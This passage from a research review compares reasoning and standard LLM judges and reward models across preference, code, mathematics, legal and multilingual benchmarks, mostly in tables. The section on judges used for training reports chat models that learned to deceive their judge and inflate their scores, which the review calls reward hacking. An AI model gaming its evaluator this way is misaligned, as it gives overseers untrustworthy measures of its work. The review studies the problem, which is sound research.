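| RM-R1 7B, distilled | 45.1 | 65.8 | 42.9 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| RM-R1 14B, instruction-tuned | 59.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 14B, distilled | 59.3 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 68.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, instruction-tuned | 63.6 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
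| RM-R1 32B, distilled | 62.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 63.9 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 70.5 | 83.8 | 51.8 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7b (scalar) | 67.9 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 68.3 |

The distilled start added 12 to 17 points on RM-Bench's Math, but it never helps here. At 32B it lowers the overall score by 3.2 points, with about four fifths of that loss coming from harmlessness. The two 32B judges are within two points of each other on helpfulness, and the 14B judges are nearly level everywhere. As on RM-Bench, the two kinds of judge also differ in their prompts and, at 7B, in their base models, so these results don't prove that prior reasoning training harms a preference judge.

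Judging helpfulness doesn't seem to require long reasoning. Eurus-RM-7b, a small scalar model, beats every RM-R1 judge on both helpfulness measures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher still.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, however, reasoning helped most on the preference suite, RMB. At 32B, the version that reasons scored 73.0% and the verdict-only control scored 65.9%, a gain of 7.1 points. The gains were 0.5 points on RewardBench and 3.7 on RM-Bench.

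The control may have become worse during training, though. Trained on only the 9,000 or so distillation examples, it scored 66.9%, a point more than with the full data, while the reasoning version improved from 72.0% to 73.0% with the full data. Chen and colleagues give no RMB score for the original 32B model, but Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger model not trained as a judge, scored 72.3%. Perhaps a judge trained to give only verdicts, on data that is mostly mathematics and code, learns shortcuts that fail on ordinary requests, and writing out its reasons prevents this. Reasoning would then help the judge during training rather than when it reaches each verdict.

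*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger improvement on the test set of Auto-J, an earlier judge. After Qwen-2.5-32B was trained to reason about preference pairs, its agreement with the labels rose from 59.6% to 75.8%. The same training added only 5 points on RewardBench's Reasoning split. These scores are from before and after training, so practice at judging, rather than reasoning, could account for much of the improvement. CompassJudger-32B, an earlier judge trained on about two million examples, reached 80.7% on the Auto-J test set.

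### PPE: preference and correctness in one suite

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict how well a language model will perform after training with a given reward model. PPE has one part made up of Chatbot Arena votes and another made up of answers to questions with checkable solutions. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the first part contains 16,038 preference pairs, and the second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each.

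The correctness half draws on five tests: MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). *J1* reports results on both halves for several judges, with each pair shown in one random order.

| Judge | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (standard) | 56.4 | 54.7 |
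| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers (reasoning) | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| J1 8B (reasoning) | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (standard) | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers (reasoning) | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner 70B (reasoning) | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1 70B (reasoning) | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 68.0 | 76.5 |

At 70 billion parameters, the three reasoning judges scored 4.5 to 7.2 points higher than the standard Llama model on correctness. On preference, their scores differed from the standard model's by less than half a point in either direction. The standard model scored about the same on both halves (65.9% and 65.7%), so room for improvement can't explain the difference.

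At 8B, by contrast, J1 gained almost as much on preference (3.9 points) as on correctness (4.5 points). All the larger judges score between 65.6% and 68.0% on preference, whatever their training, which suggests a practical limit due partly to disagreement among the voters. The 8B model started about ten points below that level, so it still had room to improve.

J1's training data could also limit its preference score. Of its 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 come from real chat requests, but their rejected answers respond to altered versions of those requests. A judge can learn from such pairs to detect answers that don't address the request, as in RewardBench's Chat Hard, without learning what people like. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers wasn't trained on these pairs and its preference score is just as flat.

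Within the correctness half, J1 70B gained the most on MATH (12.9 points), followed by MMLU-Pro (6.9), MBPP-Plus (6.4), IFEval (5.0) and GPQA (4.7). The gain on instruction following (IFEval) was slightly larger than on graduate-level science (GPQA) and far larger than on human preference. A benchmark that counts instruction following as chat will hide this difference.

A generative judge can also do worse than a scalar model on both preference and correctness. *J1* reprints earlier results for two 27B models from DeepSeek, both trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM, scored 68.3% on preference and 66.7% on correctness. DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a critique before scoring, got 64.7% and 59.8%. Combining 32 critiques with the help of another model raised its scores to 67.2% and 63.2%, still below the scalar model's. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek-GRM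 was also trained on a large set of judging examples.

### Creative writing

If reasoning helps a judge find mistakes, it should help least with pairs in which neither answer contains one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to collect such pairs in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including poetry, fiction and advertising.

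Twenty models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 for unusable text to 3 for text fit to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. Length may still help a judge identify the preferred text, because the preferred English texts vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

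| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, instruction-tuned (reasoning) | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, distilled (reasoning) | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, distilled (reasoning) | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro (standard, prompted) | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning, prompted) | 65.7 | 62.7 |
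| Claude 4 Opus, thinking (reasoning, prompted) | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenAI o3, high effort (reasoning, prompted) | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The three RM-R1 judges, which are reasoning reward models, average about 65% over both languages, about 12 points above the 52.7% that Ying and colleagues report for scalar models. Ying and colleagues conclude that reasoning reward models reach 81.8%, a 29-point lead, but that figure comes from one judge in one language.

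The comparison is also weak on scalar reward models. One of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Another, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, has the same English scores as AceMath in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

The two 7B RM-R1 judges differ by 25 points in English although both reason, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. RM-R1's rubric training might, since only the instruction-tuned judge learned to write its own criteria for chat tasks. But the same judge was unremarkable on RMB, where it trailed GPT-4o on every measure. Its English scriptwriting score of 85.9% is also odd, because it doesn't match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 22 or 23 pairs, as all the other judges' scores in that genre do. I would not rely much on this result until someone repeats it.

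Reasoning made little difference among general-purpose models given a judging prompt. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy, although they counted DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models. If those three are counted as reasoning models instead, the eight reasoning judges average 56.6% in English and the remaining six average 54.0%. Some of those six can also reason, which makes the comparison less clear.

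OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It tended to choose the text that the annotators had rejected. Longer reasoning won't correct a judge whose standards differ from the annotators'.

*Beyond Correctness* tested no scalar model trained for creative writing. *LitBench* (2025) did, training both scalar and generative reward models on stories with labels from Reddit. Both kinds beat the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73%, and the paper calls scalar training the most reliable choice for this task. However, people comparing newly generated stories disagreed with the trained reward model about 40% of the time.

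### Which everyday requests need reasoning

A category of ordinary requests can mix items that need reasoning with items that don't. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this mix on PandaLM, a human-labeled test set that, according to *Reward Reasoning Model*, covers qualities such as clarity and formality. They had a model rate each comparison from 1 to 10 for how much reasoning it required, and counted those rated 5 or higher as reasoning-heavy.

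They then compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one with plain fine-tuning on judging examples, and JudgeLRM, which used reinforcement learning on the same training set to learn to reason before scoring. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Category | Reasoning-heavy items | Original model | Change from plain fine-tuning | JudgeLRM's lead over plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
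| Office productivity | 6.7% | 59.7 | +15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | +8.4 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 57.2 | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | +5.6 | +4.5 |

For each ten-percentage-point increase in a category's share of reasoning-heavy items, the benefit of plain fine-tuning falls by about 4 points and JudgeLRM's lead over plain fine-tuning grows by about 2. The first trend is loose (R² = 0.53), and five categories are too few to establish it, while the second fits closely (R² = 0.95).

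Combined, the two trends mean that JudgeLRM's total improvement over the original model still shrinks by about 2 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of reasoning-heavy items. Reasoning recovers only about half of what plain fine-tuning loses in these categories.

The ratings are doubtful. One item asks for the solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two answers are x = 2 and x = 0. The rating model gave it a 3 because checking an answer takes only substitution, but then accepted x = 2 as correct, although substituting 2 gives −20 instead of 0. A comparison of two sets of study notes on American history got a 7. It is unclear what the ratings measure, but they don't match the division between mathematics and chat.

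On the full PandaLM test set, JudgeLRM scored 75.1 and the plain fine-tuned judge scored 68.0. JudgeLRM led by only 1.7 points on another test set, which was labeled by GPT-4. Both judges were trained on GPT-4's labels, so the plain judge may have done well on that set because the test labels came from the same model as its training labels.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for small judges. Phi-4, a standard model, ranked first and its reasoning version fourth when compared with human ratings of summaries. When compared with large models' ratings of conversations, the reasoning version ranked first and Phi-4 ninth. The two tests use different material, so the source of the ratings may not explain the change in ranking, but agreement with a large model is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

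### Judges used to train other models

A benchmark only estimates how useful a judge will be for training other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that usefulness directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests whose answers have no simple check. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, score answers from 0 to 9, treated its scores as ground truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them.

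The standard judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning, earning more reward the closer their score came to the target. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Throughout, gpt-oss-120b graded the chat models on 1,000 requests they had not trained on.

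Before fine-tuning, the Qwen3 judges generally agreed more with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned. Fine-tuning closed most of that gap on scores, but the gap persisted on pairs, where reasoning raised an 8B judge's agreement from 79.8% to 85.0% before fine-tuning and from 90.0% to 94.8% after it. The requests were open-ended, but the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, itself a reasoning model, rather than from people.

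The table shows each judge's agreement on ordinary test answers alongside what happened in training. Agreement is measured as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Grades that gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B standard | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B standard, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
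| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B reasoning, full training | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B reasoning, full training | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

Scores from the judges used in training kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's grades fell. This is a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from its judge without getting better at the task.

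Agreement on the test set did not predict this outcome. The 14B standard judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the chat models trained against it still ended up reward hacking. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced models whose grades stayed high. This is probably because the test answers came from ordinary models and included few that a judge would overrate. Training against a judge pushes a model toward such answers.

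Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the highly graded models and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of answering the request. Its outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2. The model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing section, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. Warnings in gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not stop the deception.

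The reasoning judges had apparently learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b so well that they shared its weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows that two judges with similar accuracy can train very different models, but not that the reasoning judge trains better ones. Testing that would require human readers. Frick and colleagues trained models with different reward models and had people on a public platform compare the results, but they describe the full procedure as too expensive for routine use.

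## Single-domain suites: code, mathematics, law and other languages

Reasoning judges keep a clear lead on larger and harder collections of code and mathematics problems, although the lead can shrink when a strong model made the mistakes. The lead almost disappears on Chinese legal questions. A multilingual version of RewardBench shows nearly the same pattern as the English original.

Single-domain suites are useful because the general benchmarks have few hard items in any one field. JudgeBench, for example, has only 73 Coding pairs and 90 Math pairs.

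### Programming contests

*CodeJudgeBench* has 5,352 pairs based on contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge chooses between two programs. In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a broken program with its error message, and chooses between two fixes. In test generation (840 pairs), it sees the problem and two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and picks the one whose expected output is correct.

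The scores average both answer orders, and general-purpose models get JudgeBench's prompt, which asks for their own solution first.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (standard) | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (standard, trained to judge) | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
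| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

All the standard judges averaged below 60%. Qwen3-8B beat the much larger Skywork-Critic-70B by about 12 points on code generation and repair, but by only 5 on test generation, where it did little better than guessing.

The two 32B models make a fairer comparison because both are built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size. One had extra training on code, and the other is a distilled reasoning model. The reasoning model still scored 8 points higher on code generation and repair and 15 points higher on test generation.

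Reasoning judges do worst on test generation. The 17 in the study average 67% on this task, compared with 72% on code generation and 73% on repair. The judge has no program to inspect, so it must work out the correct outputs itself. Standard judges average only 51%, so reasoning judges lead by at least as much here as on the other tasks.

*CodeJudgeBench* also divides each task into Easy, Medium and Hard pairs. The lowest scores are on Hard code generation, where the reasoning judges average 46%, below chance. But a pair counts as Hard when few of the strongest judges get it right, and those judges are all reasoning models. The reasoning judges' low scores on Hard pairs are therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

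Reasoning helped less when the programs came from a stronger programmer. When the judges saw only the code, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B led Skywork-Critic-70B by 23 points on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (81.1% against 57.7%), but by only 3 points on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger programmer (60.2% against 57.0%). Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect program from the same model, so the Gemini pairs probably come from harder problems and contain subtler bugs, and longer reasoning helps little when the judge can't solve the problem.

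Training on problem-solving seems to help more than training on judging. *CodeJudgeBench* includes three reasoning judges trained from the same 14B model:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the starting model | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| RM-R1-14B, trained to judge | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| DeepCoder-14B, trained to write code | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
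| AceReason-Nemotron-14B, trained on mathematics, then code | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 |

RM-R1 used its own prompt, which may explain part of its deficit. AceReason has a strong position bias. It scored slightly higher than Qwen3-14B on single pairs, but lower when a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one in a set of five.

Reasoning doesn't make code judges stable either. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. The version of *CodeJudgeBench* published in July 2026 adds that renamed variables and misleading comments affect verdicts.

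### Mathematics, one answer at a time

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LIBRA*, tested judges on 3,740 answers to hard mathematics problems from the top difficulty level of MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. The researchers count 204 problems, but the three sources they list add up to 194. Five reasoning models wrote the answers, half of which are wrong. The judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is correct.

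Llama-3.1-70B scored 50.9%, and the other standard judges and scalar reward models scored between 55.1% and 69.1%. Four general-purpose reasoning models scored between 73.7% and 78.8%. Libra-RM-32B-MATH, which Zhou and colleagues trained to reason about this kind of question, scored 81.7%.

The overall scores combine two abilities:

accuracy = ½ × (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

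The counts that Zhou and colleagues publish give both shares for several judges:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard) | 77.4% | 57.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 88.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 90.5% | 67.3% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH (reasoning) | 88.9% | 74.7% |

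DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 only because it accepts more correct answers, and it rejects slightly fewer wrong ones. Both rates depend partly on how strict each judge is, since a stricter DeepSeek-R1 would reject more answers, both correct and wrong. Even so, the reasoning judges here are much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

Several features of the test make the mistakes hard to catch. The answers come from reasoning models, and Zhou and colleagues removed the long working that preceded each final solution, along with any false starts or signs of doubt in it. The judge also gets only one answer, so there is no disagreement between two results to show that at least one is wrong.

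A judge that hasn't solved the problem itself may also follow the answer it is rating and accept its errors. Zhou and colleagues' prompt has the judge solve the problem before evaluating the answer. Qwen3-32B rejected 68.0% of wrong answers with this prompt, compared with 56.1% under another prompt for rating single answers, and accepted nearly the same share of correct answers (88.2% and 87.5%). The other prompt also lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 73.7% to 59.8%, well below GPT-4.1's, so a poor prompt can remove a reasoning judge's whole advantage.

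Code reviewers can have the opposite problem and reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models on reviewing computer hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Accuracy on pairs can hide both kinds of error, because a judge that is too trusting or too suspicious may still rank the two answers correctly.

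More accurate judges were also more useful for training in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had seven judges label answers to problems without using the answer key, then trained two models on each judge's labels. Training on labels from Libra-RM-32B-MATH raised a 7B model's AIME 2025 score from 39.2% to 43.3%. This experiment, unlike the one on general requests, tested the trained models against known answers, so they could not have raised their scores by fooling a judge.

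### Chinese law

Legal questions often have definite answers, but a judge may need to know the statute or the standard that an examiner would apply. *LegalRewardBench* has 1,331 pairs at five levels:

- **Knowledge** (306 pairs): recalling statutes and procedure
- **Understanding** (228 pairs): summarising documents and extracting information from them
- **Analysis** (377 pairs): examining evidence and identifying disputed issues
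- **Decision** (296 pairs): predicting sentences and judgments, and planning legal work
- **Writing** (124 pairs): drafting documents such as indictments and defence pleadings

Legal annotators wrote a marking scheme for each question, and a simple rule or a language model scored the answers against it. Law students then checked the resulting pairs, and the benchmark keeps only those on which the student agreed with the automatic preference.

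The table shows accuracy with reasoning off, then on. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.5 → 91.8 | 81.6 → 81.4 | 86.6 → 87.0 | 86.7 → 87.5 | 81.5 → 82.7 | 86.2 → 86.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 → 89.2 | 73.3 → 74.1 | 84.2 → 84.9 | 82.3 → 82.1 | 77.8 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 83.0 |
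| Qwen3-14B | 74.7 → 76.6 | 72.2 → 70.4 | 80.6 → 85.0 | 77.5 → 76.7 | 79.0 → 75.4 | 77.0 → 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 → 76.5 | 71.9 → 68.9 | 82.5 → 80.0 | 76.0 → 76.9 | 71.4 → 70.6 | 76.6 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3 → 71.9 | 69.1 → 70.2 | 81.7 → 82.2 | 72.3 → 74.7 | 63.7 → 69.0 | 73.1 → 74.9 |
| Average gain | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

*LegalRewardBench* concludes that reasoning usually improves performance, which is true of four of the five models. But the gains are small. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points overall, compared with 19 on RewardBench's Reasoning split, even though it had slightly more room to improve on LegalRewardBench. Many of the differences could be due to chance, especially on Writing, where the results range from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 5.2.

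Reasoning helps least on Understanding, where three of the five models did worse with it. Many of these tasks supply the document that the answer should summarise or reorganise, so this result fits poorly with the idea that reasoning helps when the judge can work out the better answer from the text. Knowledge is the only level at which all five models improved, although its questions depend on recall. For example, one asks for the text of Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law.

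With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B scored 77.8% without a reference answer and 86.1% with one. The gain was 14 points on Knowledge, 12 on Understanding and 9 on Decision, but only 3 on Analysis and Writing. This suggests that the reference answers supplied information the judge lacked. On Understanding, for example, even the whole document may not show which points earn marks. Information about the policy behind the labels helped similarly on the Safety splits.

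The default limit of 4,096 tokens per judgment may also have cut some long reasoning short, in which case these results understate its benefit.

Training results differ somewhat. *LegalRewardBench* trained a scalar judge and a generative judge from Qwen3-8B on the same 39,000 legal pairs. The generative judge scored 11 points higher on Understanding and Analysis, 9 on Writing and 4 on Decision, but 4 points lower on Knowledge. This looks more like the split between recall and reasoning seen on JudgeBench. However, the scalar judge ended up less accurate overall than the untrained Qwen3-8B, so part of the gap reflects unsuccessful scalar training. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B, the scalar judge scored higher overall.

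### Twenty-three languages

M-RewardBench tests whether RewardBench results carry over to other languages. According to *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), it consists of RewardBench items translated into 23 languages, plus a translation test. Jayarao and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on a random fifth of the items in the four original categories.

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Gain in English |
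|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.95 | 93.85 | −0.10 | +0.98 |
| Chat Hard | 56.47 | 67.34 | +10.87 | +18.69 |
| Safety | 78.58 | 83.01 | +4.43 | +3.51 |
| Reasoning | 73.29 | 93.61 | +20.32 | +19.02 |
| Average | 75.57 | 84.45 | +8.88 | +10.55 |

The gain on Reasoning is about as large as in English, perhaps because numbers, formulas and code change little in translation. It ranges from 14 points in Portuguese to 27 in Korean. Chat Hard also improves in every language, but its average gain is only slightly more than half the gain in English. The right choice in a Chat Hard pair often depends on exactly what the user asked, and a small model may miss such details more easily in a language it knows less well.

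Reasoning raises accuracy in other languages but does not close the gap with English. The standard judge averages 3.5 points lower in other languages than in English, and the reasoning judge averages 5.2 points lower. A larger model may avoid most of this drop. *mR3* (2025) lists a 49B multilingual reasoning judge from the Nemotron family at 89.0% on M-RewardBench and 89.6% on the English benchmark.

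Results for individual languages are much less certain. The average gain was 4.8 points in Simplified Chinese and 10.3 in Traditional Chinese, two written forms of the same language. On Chat, the model's score fell 11 points in Simplified and rose 3 in Traditional. The Chat test used a fifth of RewardBench's Chat split, only about 70 pairs per language, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

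## One model family with reasoning on and off across three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the usual summary most directly, running the same three Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and code, where it also produced the largest gain per extra token. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there.

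### What stays fixed

The set-up stays the same across all three benchmarks, so readers can compare the gains from reasoning more reliably. Most comparisons so far cover only one benchmark, or change the model's training along with its reasoning.

The test covers 620 items from JudgeBench, 2,985 from RewardBench and 1,763 from RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties domain. RewardBench 2 normally has three bad answers per prompt, but Zhang and colleagues describe every item as a choice between two responses. They apparently kept one bad answer per prompt, which raises the chance level from 25% to 50% and makes their scores higher than official ones. They don't mention showing the judge each pair in both orders.

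For each domain, they plot the gain against a cost ratio:

cost ratio = tokens used with reasoning / tokens used without reasoning

The best domains for reasoning are those with a large gain and a low ratio. Zhang and colleagues published the domain results only as points on a chart, without the values, but they do give averages:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Errors removed | Cost ratio |
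|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.04 | 78.35 | +8.31 | 28% | 19.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.96 | 86.50 | +4.54 | 25% | 6.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.20 | 87.86 | +5.66 | 32% | 6.36 |

The paper does not specify which test items these averages cover. The cost ratios come from runs in which the model could choose whether to reason, but it reasoned more than 99% of the time, so the ratios should be about the same if it always reasoned.

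Reasoning adds the most points to the smallest model's accuracy, but it also increases that model's computation by far the most. A developer would do better to switch to the 4B model, which is 3.6 points more accurate without reasoning than the 1.7B model is with it. If the two models' short explanations are about equally long, the 1.7B model with reasoning also needs roughly eight times as much computation per verdict as the 4B model without it.

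Without reasoning, going from the 4B model to the 8B model adds only 0.24 points, while turning on reasoning in the 4B model adds 4.5.

These ratios seem to count only the judge's output, because the 4B figure of 6.25 fits Jayarao and colleagues' estimate for generating output with the same model. Their estimate for total computation is much lower.

### Domain figures from a similar test

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives domain scores for a similar comparison, using versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B trained to judge in two modes. In the fast mode, the model's first token is its verdict, A or B. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the same model to the slow mode, where it reasons before choosing.

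| Benchmark and split | 4B, fast → slow | 8B, fast → slow |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 90.9 → 93.9 (+3.0) | 88.1 → 94.4 (+6.3) |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 78.2 → 80.3 (+2.1) | 84.2 → 85.0 (+0.8) |
| RewardBench, Safety | 86.4 → 88.9 (+2.5) | 86.3 → 89.5 (+3.2) |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 86.8 → 93.8 (+7.0) | 89.1 → 94.8 (+5.7) |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 75.8 → 76.6 (+0.8) | 82.7 → 83.9 (+1.2) |
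| RM-Bench, Math | 73.1 → 87.2 (+14.1) | 75.7 → 89.4 (+13.7) |
| RM-Bench, Code | 61.8 → 65.9 (+4.1) | 64.9 → 75.8 (+10.9) |
| RM-Bench, Safety | 92.1 → 93.4 (+1.3) | 93.1 → 94.5 (+1.4) |
| JudgeBench, Knowledge | 63.6 → 58.0 (−5.6) | 62.6 → 61.9 (−0.7) |
| JudgeBench, Reasoning | 66.8 → 77.0 (+10.2) | 58.6 → 77.6 (+19.0) |
| JudgeBench, Math | 75.4 → 82.1 (+6.7) | 78.4 → 82.1 (+3.7) |
| JudgeBench, Coding | 65.5 → 70.2 (+4.7) | 67.9 → 81.0 (+13.1) |

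Turning reasoning on lowers accuracy only on the Knowledge split, where it does so at both model sizes. It raises accuracy by one to three points on Safety and by more on mathematics and code. The largest improvement is outside mathematics and code, on JudgeBench's Reasoning questions, such as logic puzzles.

The chat results reverse the earlier pattern, in which untrained Qwen3 models gained far more on Chat Hard than on Chat. The fast 8B judge scores 84.2% on Chat Hard, about 20 points above the score Yue and colleagues measured for the untrained 8B model with reasoning off. Nearly three quarters of the judge's 20,000 training pairs came from the Skywork preference collection. Its score is further evidence that a judge can learn from suitable preference pairs to recognise Chat Hard's attractive but wrong answers without long reasoning.

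The pattern also appears in judges that evaluate answers about images. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of two model families, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, and found that thinking helped more on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended tasks. At 8 billion parameters, thinking improved results on both kinds of task. At around 30 billion, it did not significantly improve InternVL3.5's results, and it slightly lowered Qwen3-VL's results on open-ended tasks.

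*SLMJury* found the reverse in a test of 13 small judges. On three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), eight of the judges were 2% to 7% more accurate when they gave a quick verdict. On general tasks, longer reasoning helped eight of the 13. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.43% with a ten-token verdict to 94.55% with more room to reason.

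Differences between the problems may explain the disagreement. *SLMJury* attributes the mathematics result to answers that a judge can check by matching a number or symbol, and GSM8K consists of school-level word problems. JudgeBench's competition problems require more work. If this explanation is right, a domain's name is a poor guide to whether reasoning helps, because "mathematics" includes both kinds of problem.

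### One verdict fixed and one spoiled

Zhang and colleagues use individual cases to explain their results. On the question about how many times 7 divides 50!, the reasoning judge found the mistake with Legendre's formula, which counts how often a prime *p* divides *n*!:

⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + …

Applying the formula takes only arithmetic, so the judge needed no further facts.

The opposite case is a multiple-choice question from JudgeBench's Knowledge category about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Assistant B answered D, which the benchmark labels as correct. The reasoning judge chose Assistant A. It picked option I because that matched the use of a 128 Hz fork, and it faulted B for choosing D and for not fully explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz.

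Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant points. The complaint about 256 Hz fits that description, but the main problem seems to have been that the judge misidentified the correct option, and longer reasoning gave that mistake more chances to affect the evaluation.

The standard judge reached the correct verdict for weak reasons. It preferred B's answer because it was more detailed and chose a single option, as the user had asked. Neither reason shows that option D is medically correct, so the case is poor evidence that the standard judge evaluates answers better.

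Reasoning is often redundant, as a third case shows. On RM-Bench's question about the colour of Mars, both judges spotted the error, but the reasoning judge took longer.

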